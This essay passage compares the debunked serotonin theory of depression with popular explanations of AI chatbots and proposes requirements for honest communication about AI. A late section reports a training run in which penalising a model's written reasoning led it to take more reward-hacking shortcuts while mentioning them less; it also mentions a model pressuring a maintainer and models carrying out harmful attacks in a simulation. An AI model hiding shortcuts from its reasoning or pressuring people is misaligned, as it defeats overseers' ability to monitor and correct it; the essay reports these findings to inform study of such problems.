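The psychiatrists were protecting their patients' confidence in a treatment and their profession's reputation. They ended their reply by hoping that the review wouldn't deter anyone from using antidepressants. But Moncrieff told The Hospitalist that her critics "don't want to let the cat out of the bag" about serotonin because it challenges the use of the drugs. Some of them may have felt that way, but frightened patients can also harm themselves by stopping the drugs suddenly, as she had warned.

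Moncrieff also finds her critics contradictory, since some call the serotonin theory long dead while others still defend a serotonin abnormality. These were mostly different people, so their disagreement isn't a contradiction. One person can also consistently hold both views by rejecting a simple serotonin shortage but accepting a subtler abnormality. Michael Bloomfield, a London psychiatrist, suggested one such view, that changes in serotonin may contribute to some types of depression but disappear when researchers average all patients together. This is possible, but it's very hard to disprove until someone can identify the patients with these changes. Moncrieff (2025), in *Wishful thinking dressed up in scientific terminology*, grants that the question is technically still open, because nobody can prove a negative.

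In WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us*, Bender agrees that we pick up phrases from one another, but says we reuse them "because they're meaningful to us". As in her answer to Altman's joke, she thinks that equating people with the models devalues people. You can agree with her about human speech and still accept that a program has proved a theorem, because the value of what people say to each other doesn't depend on machines being bad at mathematics.

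Neither correction clearly reached the people who needed it. About 40% of the students in Schroder's survey still believed the chemical imbalance explanation months after the umbrella review. Earlier surveys found 80%, but they asked different people different questions, so the gap doesn't show that belief fell. Bender's answers appeared on a blogging site, where her readers had probably already followed the argument. Most Americans don't think of chatbots as word predictors, and explaining that "stochastic parrot" was only ever a metaphor wouldn't correct someone who thinks a chatbot looks up answers in a database.

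### Why corrected beliefs persist

Even when a correction reaches people, they often keep using the claim after accepting that it is false. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. In experiments from 1994, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report said that someone had carelessly stored cans of paint and gas cylinders in a closet. A later one said that the closet had been empty. Most readers remembered the correction, but many still brought up the paint and gas when asked questions such as why the fire was so intense.

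The correction had left readers without a cause for the fire. When Johnson and Seifert supplied another cause by reporting evidence of arson, readers relied much less on the paint and gas to explain it. Denying the original claim without offering another cause helped much less.

In 2020 Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky pooled 32 studies of whether false information keeps influencing people after it is corrected. Corrections reduced its influence but didn't eliminate it. They worked less well when the false claim had come from a credible source, when people had heard it several times, and when a long time passed before the correction. All three conditions applied to the serotonin story, which patients heard from doctors and advertisers for decades. Corrections worked better when they came from the source of the original claim, which suggests that a family doctor who admits having told patients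 something wrong might achieve more than a professor who denies that experts ever said it.

These studies mostly used news reports that people had read a few minutes earlier and had no personal stake in. We can't tell from them whether a patient who has explained years of illness by low serotonin would be more reluctant to give up that belief than someone reading about a stranger's warehouse, or would be glad to drop it.

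The 2022 correction of the serotonin story left patients uneasy, perhaps because it took away a cause and researchers had no simple alternative to offer. Filling the gap with whatever explanation sounds best would give patients another unsupported story to unlearn.

Dawson offers a better replacement, the pharmacologist Nicholas Giarman's comparison of depression to the anaemias. Anaemia is a shortage of healthy red blood cells or their oxygen-carrying protein. It can come from too little iron, heavy bleeding or an inherited disorder, so no blood specialist would look for one chemical cause behind every case. The comparison gives patients a reason why a drug might help one person and not another, and they don't have to believe that anyone has found the fault in their brain. Researchers could test the comparison by explaining it to people who believe in a serotonin deficiency, then asking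 them a month later what they think causes depression.

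## What honest communication of AI mechanism requires

People give up a false explanation more easily if they get another one in its place, so anyone who wants to retire "it's just autocomplete" and "it thinks like a person" needs a replacement. Critics, researchers and developers have made four main proposals: avoid mental words, use them only to describe a role the program plays, teach people a small working model of the whole system, or say little about the mechanism and report test results.

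### Avoiding mental words

Bender calls chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines". Extruding means pushing material through a shaped hole, as a pasta machine does with dough, so the phrase doesn't suggest a mind. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) argue against any word that credits a program with thought, feeling or communication. They object to "understand", and also to "ignore", because only something that can pay attention can ignore. They also deny that chatbots answer questions or make mistakes. They would instead describe what people use a system to do, so they might call a model "good for" summarising reports but not "good at" it.

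In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that researchers who name a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" are assuming what they are supposed to prove. He suggested calling the loop "G0034" and then trying to convince people that G0034 did some part of understanding.

ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966, followed simple rules, such as turning "You hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you?" Weizenbaum expected anyone who saw the rules to realise that the program understood nothing. He was shocked by how people treated it, including his secretary, who asked him to leave the room so he wouldn't see her conversations with it. Bender thinks people reflexively imagine an author behind fluent text. If so, changing the words journalists use won't stop people from imagining one.

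Describing AI without mental words often makes prose clumsy. Bender and Inie reply that odd phrases start to sound normal if enough people use them, and sometimes the plain version isn't odd. A health chatbot's notice could read, "6 out of 100 outputs contained a false statement that could cause harm".

More seriously, their replacement terms also make assumptions. In their vocabulary guide for the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, Bender and Inie suggest calling an AI agent a "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator". "Unverified" is false when Lean has checked the agent's proof, and "extruding" suggests that little happens between input and output, which the tracing of Claude contradicts. McDermott would presumably have objected to both terms. Bender and Inie could answer that a discouraging name is the safer mistake when companies spend so much on promoting flattering ones.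 That might justify using these terms in an argument with an advertiser, but they don't help someone decide whether to rely on a particular answer.

Human-like language can hide the people responsible for a system, as Bender and Inie and EPIC all worry, but it doesn't have to. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Lin describes, a tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot's misinformation and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could be separately responsible.

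### Mental words for a role

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, keep ordinary words such as "believes" but apply them to a character. A developer starts the chatbot with hidden text describing a helpful assistant, and the model continues the conversation as such an assistant plausibly would. We can then say the character believes Paris is the capital of France without saying the network believes anything. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan notes that this framing lets us describe chatbots in human terms "with a degree of impunity".

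Anyone can test a prediction of this account by playing twenty questions with a chatbot. Suppose you give up and ask what object it was thinking of. If you regenerate that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. This happens because the chatbot, unlike a person playing the game, never chose an object at the start. Shanahan and colleagues think its character isn't fixed at the start either, and that the conversation keeps narrowing down what that character could be.

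"Role-Play with Large Language Models" holds that a chatbot is "role-play all the way down". "Role-play" is a slightly strange name for this, because an actor is also somebody offstage. The paper admits that the metaphor fits badly and prefers to compare the model to an improviser, or to a simulator that can produce many characters. It also admits that once a chatbot can send emails, the difference between playing an agent that acts for itself and being one "starts to look a little moot". Knowing that Mythos 5 was playing an attacker would not have made the maintainer it tried to pressure any safer.

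The framing is still useful. If a chatbot declares its love or threatens someone, the user can ask what in the conversation prompted that character and needn't conclude that its true self has emerged. But the paper is about models before post-training, so it can't show that a chatbot trained extensively on rewards is only playing a part.

### Teaching a small model of the system

Lin wants people to distinguish between how developers trained a model and how the finished product behaves, between the range of answers a model could give and the one it gave, and between being able to do a task and having aims of one's own. Lin also wants them to know where a system stores information.

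The most useful distinction for ordinary users is between the places where information is stored. A model's weights retain some of its training data in compressed form. Temporary memory holds the text the model is currently working on, including the conversation so far. The company may also keep logs and user profiles outside the model, and may use the logs to train a later one. Someone who regrets telling a chatbot a secret can ask the company which of these now contains it.

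Lin also applies the distinctions to academic publishers' rules on AI. Guidance from the publisher SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science describes language models as "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". Lin would ask which task the rule is about and how reliably a particular system does it.

Most people don't choose word prediction when asked how chatbots work, so four distinctions are a lot to teach them. But Lin is writing mainly for researchers, publishers and governments, who can spare an hour, and a user with one worry needs only the distinction relevant to it. Learning more about AI doesn't have to put people off. People who watched Chen's video on word prediction felt more positive about language models than people who watched nothing. Bender and Inie cite a 2025 finding that people who know more about AI are less keen to use it, but that is a correlation.

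### Reporting tests

The last approach is to treat a language model more like a medicine, which patients can sensibly take once it has been tested, even if nobody knows how it works. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that developers publish a short document with each model, listing its intended uses and its test results under different conditions and for different groups of people.

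Bender objects that claims about capabilities extrapolate from a limited set of test questions. She argues that without a theory of how the system gets its results, nobody knows how far those results extend. The Manhattan taxi models, for example, broke down when researchers introduced detours. Better tests can cover detours and other problems that somebody has thought of, but for the rest it helps to know something about the inner process. Test results therefore can't entirely replace explanations of mechanism, though they are what most people need when they have a single decision to make.

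### Six requirements

None of these proposals is enough by itself, but together they support six requirements for anyone who explains an AI system to people who will act on the explanation.

Speakers should say whether a claim concerns training, the way the program writes, what happens inside it, the finished product, or its measured performance. The Association for Psychological Science warns that language models can write things that are "linguistically but not scientifically plausible". That is true of some answers, but readers may take it as a limit on every product built around a language model. Lin cites PaperQA2, an agent that finds and reads full scientific papers. It scored 85.2% for precision on questions about the scientific literature, compared with 73.8% for PhD-level experts who had internet access and up to a week for each set of questions.

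Anyone explaining a mechanism should also say what the explanation does not imply. The false conclusion people draw from it usually does more damage than the explanation itself, and the speaker can often predict that conclusion. A doctor who says that a drug acts on serotonin can add that this doesn't mean the patient had too little of it. A denial alone may leave the listener's question unanswered, so it's better to add what would answer it. For example, someone describing how an AI system works can add that only tests can show how accurate it is.

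Kendler's advice that psychiatrists should admit what they don't know also applies to AI. Lin states, with about equal certainty, that current models' weights stay fixed during use and that the models lack consciousness. Engineers can check the weights, but no experiment has settled whether the models are conscious. Lin may well be right, but readers should be able to tell that the two claims have very different support.

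A claim about AI needs a date and the name of a system because it can go out of date quickly. Shanahan and colleagues noted in 2023 that a chatbot playing twenty questions could commit to an object if it recorded the object in hidden notes, and many chatbots now write notes before they answer. A date also shows which tests existed at the time. In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, Cheng (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when the model came out because the test for it didn't exist yet.

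Performance figures should be reported for each specific use, since the error rate for one use can be much higher than the average. Suppose 90 of a health chatbot's 100 test questions are about general health and it gets 2% of them wrong, while the other 10 are about stopping medication and it gets 30% of those wrong. The overall error rate is (90 × 0.02 + 10 × 0.30) / 100 = 4.8%. Rosa, the imagined patient who wants to come off an SSRI, would face an error rate about six times the published figure.

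Finally, speakers should disclose what they stand to gain. Companies sell these systems, and critics have interests too, though usually smaller ones. Bender, for example, co-wrote a book called *The AI Con*. But disclosure can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had advisers help people estimate the value of jars of coins. Advisers who earned more when the estimates were high gave more inflated advice if they had to disclose this, and the people they advised didn't discount it enough. Disclosure is therefore a poor substitute for having somebody without a stake run the test.

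### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) found that people's trust in numbers and their source fell only slightly when they were told how uncertain the numbers were. In five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website, people read facts on subjects such as immigration and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty. They noticed the uncertainty, and most of the fall in trust came from uncertainty expressed in words rather than as a numerical range. The finding is relevant to companies and doctors, who may fear that people will stop listening if they admit what they don't know.

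Later work found that openness can even increase trust among sceptics. Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, compared persuasive messages with balanced ones that disclosed risks and uncertainties. British readers found the balanced message about COVID-19 vaccines as trustworthy as the persuasive one, and the balanced message about nuclear power more trustworthy. People who began with neutral or negative views consistently trusted the balanced messages more. But the persuasive message won more votes for nuclear power, even though readers trusted that message less. A company that mainly wants customers could reasonably conclude that honesty would lose it some.

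Both studies concerned facts and policies rather than chatbots. *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) came closer, with an experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often, but they got more questions right, so some loss of trust was an improvement. The impersonal phrase "It's not clear, but" had a similar but weaker effect, which could have been due to chance.

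That result complicates Bender and Inie's objection to chatbots using "I". The study is a reason to test a plainer phrase before insisting on it, though it doesn't prove that the first-person wording works better. Any such phrase is useful only if the system's answers are wrong more often with it than without it.

Reporting a numerical range seems the safest way to apply these findings. If Rosa's chatbot gave harmful answers to 6 out of 100 test questions, the true rate could easily be from about 3% to 12%. Giving her that range shows her how small the test was.

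### How laboratories describe their own systems

The largest AI companies publish long documents, often called system cards, about their new models. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) mostly reports tests. It spends about a page on how Google trained the model and about eleven pages assessing whether the model could manipulate people. It has separate sections on outside testing and on the key assumptions behind its assessment of whether people could lose control of the model, and this is some attempt to separate findings from guesses.

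Much of the report concerns severe dangers such as weapons and hacking, which are sensible subjects for a regulator. But Rosa wants to know how often a chatbot gets a dose wrong, and she won't read 90 pages to find out. Google also chose what to include in a report about its own product. The outside tests help with that, provided the testers can publish results Google dislikes.

The wording in the products is much less careful. Many chatbots display "Thinking" while they write text before the answer. In a 2026 paper whose abstract appears in Language Log's *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* (2026), LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni argue that terms such as "hallucination", "chain-of-thought" and "agent" combine a narrow technical meaning with a broader, often human-like one. They call this strategic polysemy. A company can benefit from the human meaning in its advertising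 and fall back on the technical one when somebody objects.

It's hard to show that anyone planned this, since engineers have always borrowed everyday words. Critics can benefit from ambiguity in the same way, such as by using "stochastic parrot" as a claim about what models can't do and defending it as a metaphor. But companies control their own labels and could easily change this one. "Working notes" would describe the text without implying that the user is watching a mind at work.

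### Why displayed reasoning is not a readout

A chatbot's written reasoning becomes part of the text it continues from, so that reasoning can affect the answer, and a long calculation may depend on it. But the network also does a lot of computation to produce each token, and none of that appears on the screen. This is how Claude could add two numbers by one method and describe another.

Training can widen the gap between a model's written reasoning and what it actually does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways to earn the reward without doing the task properly) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model could reduce such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by mentioning them less. Similarly, a factory that cuts workers' pay for every accident in the logbook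 may get fewer entries without having fewer accidents.

In the passage Cheng quotes from Google's report, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have thought it was improving. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

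This was a small run and not part of any model that Google released. At the end of it, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, so its reasoning is worth reading. An admission there is a good reason to investigate, but the lack of one doesn't show that the model did nothing wrong. Dragan and Popa cite the result as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

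### Rewriting "it is just autocomplete"

A speaker who has only one sentence could say:

> A chatbot writes its answer one small piece at a time, which doesn't show whether the answer is right.

This keeps the true part of the slogan and blocks the worst inference from it. "Just" has gone, because it implied that nothing else mattered. But the sentence leaves out post-training and other software, and a listener still doesn't know what to do. Three sentences can fix some of that:

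> A chatbot writes its answer one small piece at a time, using a program that developers trained first to predict text and then on ratings and rewards. Many chatbots can also search the web or run other software. Chatbots can present false statements in the same confident tone as true ones, so it's worth checking anything important against a reliable source.

Now the listener knows that text prediction was only the first stage of training, and has some advice to follow. The version still has no error rate, so it can't help anyone decide whether checking is worth the trouble. A full paragraph has room for one, but only if it concerns a particular product. This one is for an imaginary chatbot with invented figures:

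> As of December 2026, PillChat runs on a language model trained to predict text and then further trained on ratings and rewards. It can also search a database of medicines. Researchers who looked inside some other models found that they work out some answers in steps and recall others from memory, but nobody has checked which PillChat does. In November we tested it on 400 questions about stopping antidepressants. It gave 24 answers that could cause harm, so the true rate for questions like these is probably between 4% and 9%. We make PillChat and ran the test ourselves. PillChat's confident tone doesn't mean that an answer is right.

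This paragraph meets all six requirements, but it is long enough that many people would skip it. An editor who had to shorten it should first cut the sentence about the inside of other models, because Rosa's decision doesn't depend on it. The paragraph also doesn't cover who can read her conversations or whether the 400 questions resemble hers.

### Rewriting "it thinks like a person"

The trouble with this slogan is mostly in "like a person", so the shortest replacement keeps the claim about solving problems and drops the resemblance:

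> A chatbot can work through some problems in steps, but not necessarily the way you would.

People who hear this have less reason to expect human mistakes from a chatbot, or a human explanation of how it got its answer. But many people take "it thinks" to mean that it has feelings, and the sentence doesn't address that. A longer version can:

> A chatbot can work through some problems in steps, but not necessarily the way you would. The reasoning it shows you is also text it has written, and may leave out things that affected the answer. Nobody has established that it feels anything, so a warm reply isn't evidence that it cares about you.

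This would be a reasonable thing to tell a lonely teenager with a companion app. It is less useful to someone about to give an AI agent access to their email, who needs to know how such systems behave:

> In November 2026, AI systems proved a conjecture that had been open since the 1970s. Some AI systems can therefore solve very hard problems, but that doesn't mean they share our motives or do what they say is right. In a simulation the same year, several models often carried out an attack in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm someone. Researchers don't fully know why. Nobody has established whether any model has experiences. The companies that make these models did some of this research.

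The paragraph gives evidence of great ability and bad conduct, which the slogan "it thinks" conflates with having a mind. The paragraph still has no figure for the email agent, because the slogan wasn't about any particular use. The person with the email account should ask how often this agent, with these permissions, has sent or deleted something it shouldn't have.
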